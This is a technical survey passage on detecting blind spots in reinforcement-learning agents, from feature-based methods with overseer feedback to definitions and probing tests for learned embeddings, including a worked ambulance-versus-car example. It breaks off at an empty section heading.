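# Finding blind spots in deep reinforcement-learning agents that learn their own state representation

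## Blind spots in agents whose features are known

In reinforcement learning, an agent has a blind spot when it treats different situations as the same and so acts wrongly in at least one of them. The standard example is a driving agent trained in a simulator with no emergency vehicles. Its representation of the road doesn't distinguish an ambulance from a large white car, so it drives on when it should pull over. More training in the same simulator will not help, because the agent never encounters an ambulance there.

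Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An *agent*, which may be a robot or a program, acts in an *environment* and receives a *reward*, a number that scores how well it is doing. Its *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over time. An action's *Q-value* is the total reward to expect from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes an agent that keeps an internal state and updates it from whatever the environment sends back. The policy picks actions from this state alone, so information that never reaches the state cannot influence the action.

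Robots often learn in simulation because modern simulators can run thousands of robots in parallel without breaking hardware or injuring anyone. But simulators only approximate the world. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) catalogue the differences between the two, which they call the *reality gap*. For example, simulators treat bendable parts as rigid, rarely model the battery, and represent people as simple figures with preset movements. Leaving out ambulances is a cruder error than getting friction slightly wrong, but both are part of the reality gap.

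In July, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars that it had documented cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and failing to respond to flashing lights. NHTSA does not attribute these failures to a missing feature in the letter, and a car that perceives an ambulance can still get in its way.

We need a few more terms to say where the agent loses information about the ambulance. The *true state* is everything that matters for choosing well, whether or not the agent can perceive it. The *observation* is what reaches the agent: a camera image, a text, a sensor reading, or a list of numbers picked by an engineer, called *features*. Agents in *deep* reinforcement learning, which use neural networks with many layers, usually take raw input such as an image. One part of the network, the *encoder*, turns the observation into a vector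 of numbers, the *embedding*, and a last part, the *head*, turns the embedding into an action or a value. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) illustrates the encoder's purpose with a car in a busy city. The encoder should discard the colour of the buildings and the species of the roadside trees, but keep the traffic lights and the positions and speeds of other vehicles.

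A good representation should merge some states. For example, two streets that differ only in their trees should look alike to the agent. *Merged states*, also called aliased states, do harm only when they need different actions. The first methods for finding harmful merges dealt with agents whose observations were short, known lists of features. For these agents, the whole problem can be stated in one line.

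### The 2018 definition

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two sets of states. $S_{sim}$ contains the simulator's states, the only ones the agent can represent. $S_{real}$ contains the states of the real world, which has more features, so many real states map to one simulator state. The agent starts with a policy $\pi_{sim}$ that is optimal in the simulator.

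They then add an *overseer* (they call it an oracle) who perceives the true state and judges the agent's actions. The overseer can be a person or a machine with other sensors, such as lidar, which measures shape but not colour, or a camera, which records colour but measures shape poorly. The judgment is a function $A(s,a)$, which equals 0 if action $a$ is *acceptable* in true state $s$ and 1 if it is unacceptable. An acceptable action need not be the best one, only good enough for the overseer to allow.

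A simulator state is a blind spot, $B(s_{sim}) = 1$, if

$$\exists\, s_{real} \text{ that maps to } s_{sim} \ \text{ such that } \ A\big(s_{real},\ \pi_{sim}(s_{sim})\big) = 1.$$

A simulator state is a blind spot if the action the agent takes there is unacceptable in at least one real state that looks like it. The condition "that maps to" appears only in the prose of the 2018 paper, not in its printed equation. Without this condition, driving at the speed limit on an empty road would count as a blind spot because driving at the speed limit is unacceptable somewhere else.

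The definition of a blind spot involves the agent's policy and the overseer as well as the representation. An agent that pulls over for every large white vehicle still can't tell an ambulance from an ordinary large white car, but this causes no blind spot if the overseer tolerates some needless stopping. If the overseer requires the best action every time, the agent has a blind spot whatever it does, because any action will be wrong for one of the two vehicles.

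The definition is also slightly broader than its motivation. If the action is unacceptable in *every* real state behind a simulator state, the formula still flags the simulator state, although the cause is a bad policy rather than the merging of real states. This hardly matters for an agent that is optimal in its simulator and acts in a world that mostly resembles it, but it matters a good deal for an agent that has learned badly. A later paper by some of the same researchers takes up this problem.

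Retraining the agent on its mistakes doesn't work, because the two states remain one state to the agent, and teaching it to stop for the ambulance also teaches it to stop for the car. The agent's confidence doesn't reveal the problem either, since the agent is confident in its mistakes. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) points out that methods that look for unusual inputs have a related difficulty, because a detector needs the feature that makes an input unusual, and that feature is the one missing. The paper's method leaves the policy unchanged and trains a second model to predict, for each state the agent can represent, how likely it is to be a blind spot. When the predicted risk is high, the agent asks for help.

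### Catcher and FlappyBird

The 2018 experiments used two simple video games, each in a training version and a "real" version with a feature that the agent lacks.

In Catcher, fruit falls from the top of the screen and the agent slides a paddle along the bottom. The agent's state has three features: the paddle's horizontal position, $x_p$, and the fruit's horizontal and vertical positions, $x_f$ and $y_f$. In training, the reward increases as the paddle gets closer to being under the fruit, so the agent learns to move under it. In the "real" version, the left half of the screen works as before, but some of the fruits on the right half are bad, and the state does not include fruit type. The agent earns more by moving away from a bad fruit and loses 100 points for being directly beneath it.

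When a fruit is low on the right half with the paddle right under it, the agent's description fits two true states, one with a good fruit and one with a bad one. Staying put is the best move in the first but loses 100 points in the second, so the description is a blind spot. The equivalent description on the left half fits only one true state and is safe. So although the agent cannot tell which fruit is falling on the right, its features do carry information about where it has this problem. Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that this holds in general. For example, a driving agent may have no feature for "ambulance", but it does have features for size and colour, and ambulances tend to be large and white. The assumption is necessary because no predictor built on the known features could find blind spots that were unrelated to them.

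FlappyBird has five features: the heights of the upper pipe, the lower pipe and the bird, the bird's speed, and its distance from the pipes. The agent learns to fly high and swoop down through the gap. The "real" version has a hidden feature, the pipe's material. Some pipes are copper, which can cause heavy winds near them, and the agent loses 100 points if it flies high while approaching one.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues simulated the overseer instead of using humans. They trained another agent with all the features and used its Q-values to judge actions. The simulated overseer accepted an action if its Q-value was within some margin of the best action's. A strict overseer accepted only the best action, and a lenient one rejected only the more serious mistakes.

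The method has three stages. First, an overseer gives feedback through either *corrections*, where the agent acts and the overseer interrupts it, or *demonstrations*, where the overseer plays and the agent compares the moves with its own. As a benchmark, the overseer also labels states drawn at random. The second stage aggregates the labels, because one simulator state receives many that conflict. A single "unacceptable" label on the agent's own action shows that the state is a blind spot, but no number of "acceptable" labels can rule one out, because a bad fruit may not have turned up yet. Demonstrations add noise because two different moves can both be fine. The Dawid–Skene algorithm, a standard tool for pooling unreliable labels, estimates how often each kind of label is wrong and uses this to infer whether each state is likely to be a blind spot. Finally, a random forest, a classifier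 that averages many decision trees, learns to predict blind spots from the agent's features, including in states that nobody labelled. Blind spots are rare, so the training over-represents them, and the alarm threshold is then adjusted to compensate.

In Catcher with a strict overseer, a predictor trained on labels from random states was nearly perfect, with an F1 score of 0.994 on states without labels. F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of blind spots found, and its maximum is 1. Training on labels from corrections gave 0.461. The classifier and the game were the same in both cases, but the labels covered different states. A correcting overseer steers the agent away before it reaches the most dangerous states, so those states get no labels. Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that random labelling is unrealistic, because people give feedback while somebody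 is doing the task.

A mediocre predictor can still be worth having. In FlappyBird with a lenient overseer, the agent that consulted its predictor did as follows.

| Labels used to train the predictor | Reward | Share of steps with a request for help |
|---|---|---|
| None, agent never asks | −316.17 | 0% |
| Demonstrations, with a review of mismatched moves | −373.46 | 5% |
| Demonstrations alone | −186.46 | 23% |
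| Corrections | −125.44 | 14% |
| None, agent always asks | 12.66 | 100% |

With corrections, the agent closed well over half of the gap between never asking and always asking, and it asked on about one step in seven. That is a good tradeoff, though its score of −125 is still far below the 12.66 from always asking. Surprisingly, reviewed demonstrations led to a worse score than never asking, even though the review cleans up the labels by checking each mismatched move with the overseer. The cleaner labels marked the early part of the flight as safe, so the agent did not ask, flew high, and ended up in a region that no demonstration had covered.

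Ramakrishnan and colleagues return to both weaknesses in their 2020 paper. For corrections, they use the collected data to estimate how the game moves from one state to the next, then carry each "unacceptable" label a few steps forward, to states the agent would have reached if nobody had stopped it. In Catcher, this raised the reward to about the level the agent reached when it gathered labels by playing without correction, which would be reckless outside a video game.

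They also tried a less careful overseer, which demonstrated acceptable moves at random instead of the best ones. In Catcher, the aggregation stage's accuracy rose from 0.477 to 0.929 and the classifier's F1 on unlabelled states rose from 0.258 to 0.396, but the reward fell from 44.9 to −9.7. The algorithm had sorted the states well but underestimated how common blind spots were. This set the alarm threshold too high, so the agent asked for help about half as often. A detector's F1 score is therefore an unreliable guide to how much harm it prevents. These results also relied on a budget of 50,000 labels for a game with only three features.

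A simulated overseer also has no gaps in its own perception. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues had already stressed in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (2019) that human helpers have blind spots too.

### Separating blindness from clumsiness

An agent can fail because it cannot perceive something, which calls for a new sensor or feature, or because it is bad at the task, which calls for more training. The 2018 definition counts both as blind spots. In *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021) try to separate the two with their Generative Error Model.

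In this work, an overseer watches an agent (or a person) and infers what it cannot perceive, rather than the agent learning about its own limits from feedback. The overseer has to know the complete list of true features and the optimal policy. The notation is easy to misread because the 2021 acceptability function returns 1 for an *acceptable* action, while the 2018 and 2020 papers use 1 for an *unacceptable* one.

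The model is a story about how each action comes about:

1. A mask $\mathbf{b}$ assigns a 0 or a 1 to every feature on the list, and a 1 means that the agent cannot perceive that feature.
2. Applying the mask to the true state gives the agent's observation $o$.
3. The agent fills the gaps with a guess, which yields an imagined complete state $s$. A colour-blind agent might take every object to be green.
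4. The agent takes the action that would be optimal in $s$, except that with probability $\eta$ it acts at random. This $\eta$ is the execution noise, the clumsiness.

Inference runs the story backwards. From a record $D$ of true states and the actions $a^i$ taken in them, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each combination of mask and noise level:

$$P(\mathbf{b},\eta \mid D)\ \propto\ P(\mathbf{b})\,P(\eta)\prod_i \sum_{s} P(s \mid o^i)\ \pi^{*}(a^i \mid s,\eta).$$

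Here $\pi^{*}$ is the optimal policy with the noise mixed in, and $o^i$ follows from the mask and the $i$-th true state. What separates the two causes is the pattern of the errors. A clumsy agent slips everywhere at about the same rate. A colour-blind one walks up to red objects with the same precision as to green ones, and a mask that hides colour explains this far better than any amount of randomness does. (The record also notes which actions were errors, but those notes drop out of the formula, because the true state and the action already determine them.)

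The first test used a ten-by-ten grid containing one object, which the agent should collect if it was green and avoid if it was red. The true features were the horizontal distance to the object, the vertical distance, and the colour. The agent could not perceive colour, treated every object as green, and acted at random 10% of the time. From 100 data points, the model assigned 70% probability to the correct mask, $(0,0,1)$, out of eight possible masks. It estimated the noise level poorly, assigning the highest probability to 40%, the largest of the candidate values, when the true level was 10%.

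That looks like a serious failure for a method meant to tell the two apart, but a comparison by Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggests that the noise term is worth keeping. When they fixed the noise at 1% and tested the model on an agent that acted at random 30% of the time, the model inferred extra blind spots because it had no other way to explain the random moves. When the noise could vary, the model recovered the right mask. The noise estimate seems mainly to absorb errors that blindness cannot explain, and its actual value is not very reliable.

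In the second test, human participants studied a menu of three dishes for two minutes and then cooked 25 orders from memory in a mock kitchen where nothing distinguished the salt from the sugar. About 24% of their actions were errors. The salt and sugar accounted for about 7 percentage points of this, and everything else, including forgetting, for almost 17. The model identified exactly the right pair of hidden features about 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a random guess. To keep the search manageable, the researchers limited it to the contents of the 14 ingredient locations and assumed that at most three were hidden. Even with these limits, they acknowledge that a modest blind spot with little noise can sometimes produce much the same data as no blind spot with a lot of noise.

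### What the feature list was doing

A short, known list of features makes all of this possible, and it does three separate jobs.

The method groups real states that have identical features. A good fruit and a bad fruit at the same spot give the agent the same three numbers, so their labels go into the same group, and the conflict between those labels is the evidence of a blind spot. This grouping requires exact matches, but two camera frames of the same junction almost never match in every pixel, even when the network reacts to them identically.

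Knowing the features also lets labels carry over to states that nobody judged. The random forest can learn that danger lies on the right half of the screen, under low fruit, because position is a feature and nearby values mean nearby places. Known features also make it possible to name what the agent is missing, but only if it is on the overseer's list. The 2021 mask can show that the agent is blind to colour because "colour" is on that list, but it has no entry for a distinction that nobody wrote down.

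An agent that learns its own representation has no such list. Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that a representation learned through deep reinforcement learning cannot be specified in advance. They repeated the caveat in 2020, when they proposed scaling the method up by clustering similar states or learning features that ignore visual appearance. They left both ideas for future work.

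## What counts as a blind spot in a learned embedding

The 2018 definition relies on exact repeats of a state, which an agent with a camera almost never gets. If a cloud passes or the car moves forward a metre, the encoder produces a slightly different embedding.

Let $O(s)$ be the observation that true state $s$ produces, $\phi$ the encoder and $\pi$ the head. The embedding is then $z=\phi(O(s))$ and the action is $\pi(z)$. As before, $A(s,a)=1$ means that action $a$ is unacceptable in $s$. Carried over to embeddings, the 2018 definition makes $z$ a blind spot if

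$$\exists\, s \ \text{ such that }\ \phi(O(s))=z \ \text{ and }\ A\big(s,\pi(z)\big)=1.$$

If only one true state maps to $z$, the condition reduces to "the agent errs in $s$". Every mistake then counts as a blind spot, including a badly judged turn by an agent that perceived the road correctly. When the agent drives past an ambulance, the embedding of that frame is a blind spot. The embedding of a white car may lie right beside it but isn't a blind spot, because driving on is fine there. The formula doesn't connect the two points, even though the agent errs because it treats them alike. A repaired definition needs another criterion for when two states are "the same" to the agent.

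### Language models almost never merge prompts exactly

For text, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that exact merging practically never happens. Their theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chatbots. Such a model cuts a prompt into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector, called a hidden state, at each one. The final hidden state at the last token, $\mathbf{r}(p;\theta)$, depends on the whole prompt $p$ and on the model's weights $\theta$, and the model predicts the next token from it alone. After $T$ steps of training,

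$$p\neq p' \implies \mathbf{r}(p;\theta_T)\neq \mathbf{r}(p';\theta_T) \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

A map is *injective* if it always sends different inputs to different outputs. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. The starting weights must come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training must take finitely many gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Every component must also be *real-analytic*, meaning roughly that a convergent power series describes it around every point.

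The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. The set of weights that give both prompts the same hidden state therefore has no volume, and random initialization avoids it with probability 1. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the same holds for all of them at once. It also holds after training, because a step of gradient descent cannot map a region with volume onto a set with none.

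They also looked for collisions in trained models and found none among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs. Some pairs came close, with a smallest distance of 0.001 in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Their algorithm SIPIT reconstructs a prompt from the hidden states at every position. It works through the positions in order, trying candidate tokens at each one until the model reproduces the state. On the small model GPT-2, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without an error.

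The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic with real numbers, which no computer performs. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the analysis but leaves out low-precision training, clipped gradients and ReLU, an activation function that sets every negative number to zero. In tests on Llama-3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found no collisions at full precision or after rounding the models' internal activations to 8 bits, but found a few after rounding them to 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 bits instead and found none. Whether the guarantee holds for vision transformers is still an open question. Many agents that play from pixels use ReLU networks, which can turn a whole range of images into the same zeros.

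The theorem also covers only the step from prompt to representation. If a written description of a junction omits an ambulance, the prompt is the same as it would be with no ambulance there, so even an injective model represents the two states identically.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is not the reason a probe fails on these hidden states. This is correct for exact information, but an agent's head may not be able to recover that information, because it has fixed weights and a single pass. SIPIT needs a copy of the model and a search through the vocabulary to do so.

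### An ambulance 0.01 away

Injectivity guarantees little. Suppose, for example, that an encoder gives an ambulance and a white car the same embedding except on one coordinate, where the ambulance's value is higher by 0.01. The head multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds the results to get the log-odds of braking, which it then converts into a probability. For the white car, the probability of braking is 0.10, or log-odds of −2.197.

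If the head's weight on the ambulance coordinate is at most 10, the ambulance raises the log-odds of braking by at most $10\times 0.01=0.1$, to −2.097. The probability of braking is then at most 0.109, so the agent drives on at least 89% of the time. The head would need a weight of about 440 for the agent to brake with probability 0.90.

Now suppose that lighting, dirt and viewing angle shift the coordinate at random, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If both vehicles are equally common, the best possible reader puts its threshold halfway between the two averages, so each average is 0.005, or a tenth of a standard deviation, from the threshold. The reader is then right with probability $\Phi(0.1)\approx 0.54$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is barely better than chance. A weight of 440 no longer helps, because an ordinary fluctuation of 0.05 would move the log-odds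 by 22 and the agent would brake more or less at random. In a text agent, differences in wording can have the same effect as this noise.

### Four replacement definitions

Each replacement needs a way to express that two states call for different actions. Let $\mathrm{Acc}(s)$ be the set of actions the overseer accepts in $s$. Two states *conflict* if they have no acceptable action in common:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(s)\cap \mathrm{Acc}(s')=\varnothing.$$

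The ambulance and the white car conflict only if the overseer rejects needless stops.

*QuoVLA* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter criterion for robots controlled by vision-language models. It counts two embeddings as equivalent only if the ideal predictor would output exactly the same distribution of actions for both. This criterion divides embeddings into separate classes, and the paper proves that no coarser grouping keeps everything needed to act optimally. Sharing an acceptable action is a looser criterion, and it doesn't divide states into such classes. A state may share one acceptable action with a second state and another with a third, while the second and third share none.

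The replacement closest to the 2018 wording is *exact collision*:

$$\phi(O(s))=\phi(O(s')) \quad\text{and}\quad s,s' \text{ conflict.}$$

Defining a blind spot as two states with the same embedding covers the cases that no new head could fix, since any function of the embedding gives the same output for both states. The definition leaves out the ambulance at 0.01, where the embeddings still differ. Given the injectivity theorem, it also leaves out nearly everything that could go wrong inside a language model after it receives the prompt.

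*Closeness* allows a gap of up to $\varepsilon$:

$$\lVert \phi(O(s))-\phi(O(s'))\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad s,s' \text{ conflict.}$$

This catches the ambulance for any $\varepsilon$ of at least 0.01, and it underlies searches for image pairs that look different to people but have similar embeddings. Its weakness is that $\varepsilon$ has no natural unit. Multiplying every embedding by 10 and dividing the head's weights by 10 makes all distances ten times larger but doesn't change the agent's behavior. Measurements by Nikolaou and colleagues show the same problem in real models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance grew from 0.001 in the first layer to 0.62 in the last. Rounding the weights to 8 bits increased the smallest final-layer distance about fivefold, probably not because the model had become better at distinguishing inputs.

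How much the head's outputs can differ between two embeddings depends on both the distance between them and the steepness of the head. If the head's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then embeddings within $\varepsilon$ of each other produce outputs within $L\varepsilon$. Echchahed and Castro list this kind of smoothness among the properties of a good representation, because it lets an agent generalise to states near those it has met. It also makes a near-merge dangerous, because the head gives similar outputs for the two states even if they need different actions. A check for closeness would miss embeddings that lie far apart but differ only in a direction that has no effect on the head.

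*Probe failure* replaces distance with readability. A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen property from a network's embeddings. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide a measure for this and motivate it with intercepted messages. In principle an encrypted message contains all the information in the plain text, but a reader who cannot break the code learns nothing from it. Let $Y$ be the distinction, $Z$ the embedding and $\mathcal{V}$ the class of predictors allowed, and let $f[z](y)$ be the probability that predictor $f$ gives to $y$ after seeing $z$. Then

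$$L_{\mathcal V}(Z)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[Z](Y)\big],\qquad I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to Y)=L_{\mathcal V}(\varnothing)-L_{\mathcal V}(Z).$$

Here $L_{\mathcal V}(Z)$ is the lowest average loss that an allowed predictor can reach from the embedding, and $L_{\mathcal V}(\varnothing)$ is the lowest it can reach when it sees nothing. The difference is the *predictive $\mathcal{V}$-information*: how much the embedding improves the best allowed predictor. A conflict between states is a blind spot under this definition if

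$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to Y)\le\tau$$

for some small $\tau$, where $Y$ marks which of the conflicting states the agent is in.

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, the measure equals Shannon's mutual information, which processing cannot increase. With a smaller class, processing can increase the measure, as when decryption makes a message readable. Xu and colleagues also prove that, for sufficiently simple classes, the error in estimating the measure from $n$ examples shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

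In the ambulance example, which vehicle is present is 1 bit of information if both are equally common. Without noise, a linear probe with unlimited weights can recover the whole bit. If the probe's weights cannot exceed 10, like the head's, only about 0.036 bits are usable. The limited probe still classifies every vehicle correctly, because its output is always slightly on the correct side of one half. A probe can therefore be perfectly accurate even when the signal is too faint for a head with the same weight limit to use.

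Probe failure has two further weaknesses. Somebody has to name the distinction and label examples of it, so a probe cannot discover a distinction that nobody thought of. The measure is also an average, so rare distinctions score low. If one vehicle in a thousand is an ambulance, knowing exactly which ones are ambulances provides only 0.011 bits per vehicle, and a fixed $\tau$ could flag the distinction even if the embedding captures it perfectly.

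*Unchanged output* ignores the embedding and compares what the agent does:

$$D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid z),\,\pi(\cdot\mid z')\big)\le\delta \quad\text{and}\quad s,s' \text{ conflict,}$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the embeddings of $s$ and $s'$, and $D$ is the largest difference between the probabilities the agent gives to any set of actions. This definition comes with a guarantee. Since the two sets of acceptable actions don't overlap, their probabilities in state $s$ add up to at most 1. Moving to $s'$ changes any of these probabilities by at most $\delta$. So the agent's error rates in the two states must add up to at least $1-\delta$. In the example, the agent brakes needlessly for the white car 10% of the time and drives past the ambulance 89% of the time, which adds up to 99%.

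For a reward model, the output is a score, and the corresponding test is whether the score changes when the overseer's judgment does.

Testing for blind spots by looking for unchanged output misses an agent that speeds up when it sees an ambulance, because its output does change, but for the worse. The test also requires pairs of situations that differ in the relevant distinction and little else, which are easy to make in a simulator but hard to find on a road. Even when the test finds a blind spot, it doesn't show the cause.

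| Definition | Is the ambulance a blind spot? |
|---|---|
| Exact collision | No, because the embeddings differ |
| Closeness | Yes, if $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.01 |
| Probe failure, unlimited weights | No without noise, yes with it |
| Probe failure, weights of at most 10 | Yes, because almost none of the 1 bit is usable |
| Unchanged output | Yes, because braking rises only from 0.10 to 0.11 |

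Unchanged output is the best test of whether a blind spot exists, because it means the merge is guaranteed to cause an error. Closeness and probe failure are more useful for finding candidates and working out what went wrong.

### Where the distinction gets lost

Information about the ambulance has to pass from the true state to the observation, then to the embedding, then to the action. It can disappear at any step, and each kind of loss needs a different repair.

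If the observation lacks the information, the agent needs another sensor or a better memory. Memory can help because an ambulance that is now behind a bus may have been visible two seconds ago. Echchahed and Castro note that many agents combine the last few frames or use a recurrent network, which carries information forward in time.

If the encoder discards the information, the reason is usually that the training reward never depended on it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in something the agent needs to know to act safely. *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026), a study of vision-language models, shows how much an encoder can discard. Decoders reconstructed the structure of drone photographs from the models' internal states, with scores of 0.31 and 0.65 for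 two models without a separate vision encoder and from almost 0 to 0.11 for two models with one. These scores depend on the decoders used, so a low score means that little was recovered in practice, and the information may still be present.

The remaining possibility is that the head does not use information the embedding contains. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) reports this pattern for questions about diagrams. Linear probes could read every tested property from the vision encoder and from the image positions in the language model, but the models still answered wrongly. The information may be lost as late as the final choice. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives the example of a model that always picks the same answer, although its score for the other answer reveals which one is right. Similarly, without noise, the ambulance agent's braking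 probability is 0.109 when there is an ambulance and 0.10 otherwise. This difference identifies the ambulance perfectly, but the agent still does not brake.

Researchers can tell the causes apart by freezing the encoder and replacing the head with a new one trained on actions that an overseer has approved. They then compare this network with a new network trained on the raw observations.

| New head on the frozen encoder | New network on raw observations | Likely cause |
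|---|---|---|
| Acts correctly | Acts correctly | The old head ignored the distinction |
| Fails | Acts correctly | The encoder discarded the distinction or left it too faint |
| Fails | Fails | The observation lacks it, or there are too few labels |

A simple check for the last row is to show a person the same observation. If the person can see the ambulance in the image, the sensor is not the cause.

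Nobody has to name the missing feature to run this test, because the new head learns actions directly. *The Right Future for Action* (2026) uses a linear version to compare three frozen vision encoders. A linear probe on their embeddings predicted a robot's next actions with an $R^2$, the share of variance explained, of 0.43 for V-JEPA2, 0.41 for DINOv2 and 0.27 for VGGT. VGGT did worst even though changes in its embeddings were the easiest to predict over time, so an encoder that scores well on a general measure may still be a poor input for a head.

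The new head should have the same size and the same limits on its weights as the old one. A much larger head may succeed by computing what the encoder should have computed, and its success would then show little about why the old head failed.

A probe's failure is harder to interpret than its success. In the vision-language models Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) found that linear probes had trouble reading an object's identity from the vision encoder's output but could read it again inside the language model. The language model receives the image through that encoder, so the encoder's output already contained the information in a form that was harder for a linear probe to read. A probe can also fail because it did not train properly. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes such probes and warns against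 treating their failure as a sign that the information is absent.

### What a successful probe shows

A successful probe does not show that the agent uses the information the probe found. Language-model researchers have argued about this for years, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces the dispute to a question that Hewitt and Liang raised in 2019: whether a probe reveals something the network had learned or learns the task itself from its labelled examples. Hewitt and Liang tested this by giving words consistent but meaningless labels, and probes often did well on those too.

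One response is to prefer simple probes. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, describes the common view that linear probes find features the network uses, while complex probes may find features it doesn't. Pimentel and colleagues objected to this preference in 2020, treating probing as a way to estimate how much information an embedding contains. According to the summary in *Before the Choice* (2026), they held that a probe's simplicity alone does not justify a conclusion.

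If each prompt has its own hidden state, as in the injectivity theorem, that state contains full information about every property the prompt determines. Measuring total information therefore can't distinguish a model with a blind spot from one without. $\mathcal{V}$-information avoids this problem by measuring only the information that a specified class of probes, $\mathcal{V}$, can extract. For finding blind spots, the sensible choice of $\mathcal{V}$ is a class of probes about as powerful as the agent's own head.

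That still measures what a head could use, so researchers have to intervene to find out what a model does use. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues removed a property from a language model's representation and measured how much the model's predictions changed. According to the summary in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), how well a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much the model relied on it.

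Probes can miss information that a model uses and recover information that it doesn't use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. It used *patching*, which replaces part of a model's internal state with the corresponding part computed from another input. In the middle layers, patching the parts of the state that correspond to the objects changed the model's answer, even though probes recovered little about the count. In the last layer, probes could read the count from those parts, but patching them no longer affected the answer.

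So a probe that detects ambulances shows that the observation contained them and that the encoder kept them readable. The agent may still have a blind spot. A variant of $\mathcal{V}$-information narrows the gap a little. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, measure what the embedding adds for a predictor that already knows something else, $W$. In the notation used above, the amount is the further drop in loss:

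$$L_{\mathcal V}(W)-L_{\mathcal V}(W,Z).$$

If $W$ is the agent's own output, a large value means that the embedding contains usable information about the distinction beyond what the output contains. This suggests that the error arises in the head, but only an intervention can show that the missing information would have prevented it.

### Grouping states and comparing representations with people's

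Ramakrishnan and colleagues left two extensions for future work. One is clustering similar states, which would let each cluster collect many labels so that the old pooling step works again. But clustering depends on a distance and has the same problem as closeness. If the clusters are too large, one unacceptable action flags many states that the agent handles well, and if they are too small, each label sits in its own cluster. Clustering by pixels would group scenes that look alike to a camera, so the agent's own embeddings are a better basis, ideally with distances scaled by their effect on the head.

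Their other idea, learning features that ignore visual appearance, would also give a space with fewer dimensions. That makes it easier to learn how one state leads to another, which the 2020 method must do to carry labels forward. But an ambulance may differ from a white van mainly in its appearance, and features learned in a world without ambulances would omit the markings and lights as irrelevant.

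Wang and colleagues try to group states by required action rather than visual similarity. Their system rounds a robot model's embeddings to a limited set of values and trains the rounded version to predict expert actions, which tends to remove differences irrelevant to action. This grouping is more principled, but the system learns it from demonstrations. If no demonstration includes an ambulance, nothing in training discourages the rounding from merging ambulances with cars.

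Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, bring the overseer's representation into the mathematics. A person and a robot face the same true state but receive different observations, $o_H$ and $o_R$, and turn them into representations $\phi_H(o_H)$ and $\phi_R(o_R)$. Bobu and colleagues score how well the robot's representation matches the person's as

$$\psi(\phi_R,\phi_H)=-\min_F\sum_{s}\big\lVert F^{\top}\phi_R(o_R)-\phi_H(o_H)\big\rVert_2^2-\lambda\,\dim(\Phi_R).$$

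The sum runs over states (or sequences of states, if the two have memory). The matrix $F$ is the best linear translation from the robot's representation into the person's, and the first term penalises whatever the translation fails to recover. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises the number of dimensions in the robot's representation, because spare dimensions make the robot more likely to learn accidental correlations. Bobu and colleagues require a linear translation because a complicated one would need a great many labels from the person.

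The first term measures nearly the same thing as probe failure with linear probes, but for everything the person notices at once. Xu and colleagues show that for linear predictors with fixed Gaussian errors, $\mathcal{V}$-information is $R^2$ multiplied by the variance of the target, so a smaller translation error means more usable information. In the ambulance example without noise, $F$ can multiply the coordinate by 100 and recover the distinction perfectly, so the translation error for that distinction is zero even though the robot's head cannot act on it. With the noise added, the best linear translation explains only about 1% of the variance.

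The score does not include actions, which limits its use for detecting blind spots. Missing the colour of a mug counts as much as missing an equally common and equally large difference that determines whether it is safe for the robot to move. Because the score adds up errors over all states, missing a rare ambulance also adds very little to it. Giving more weight to states that conflict can reduce both problems, but someone has to know which states those are. The person's representation is no easier to obtain, because nobody can observe it directly and the robot has to infer it from labels, comparisons or corrections.

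## Small test environments where the true state is known

In a small maze, researchers can list every true state, so they can check which ones an agent has merged and how much the merge hurt its performance. They don't need an overseer's labels or a guess about how a person would represent the maze. Studies of this kind explain how training produces merged states and have tested one way to detect them without labels.

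### How a habit makes a variable redundant

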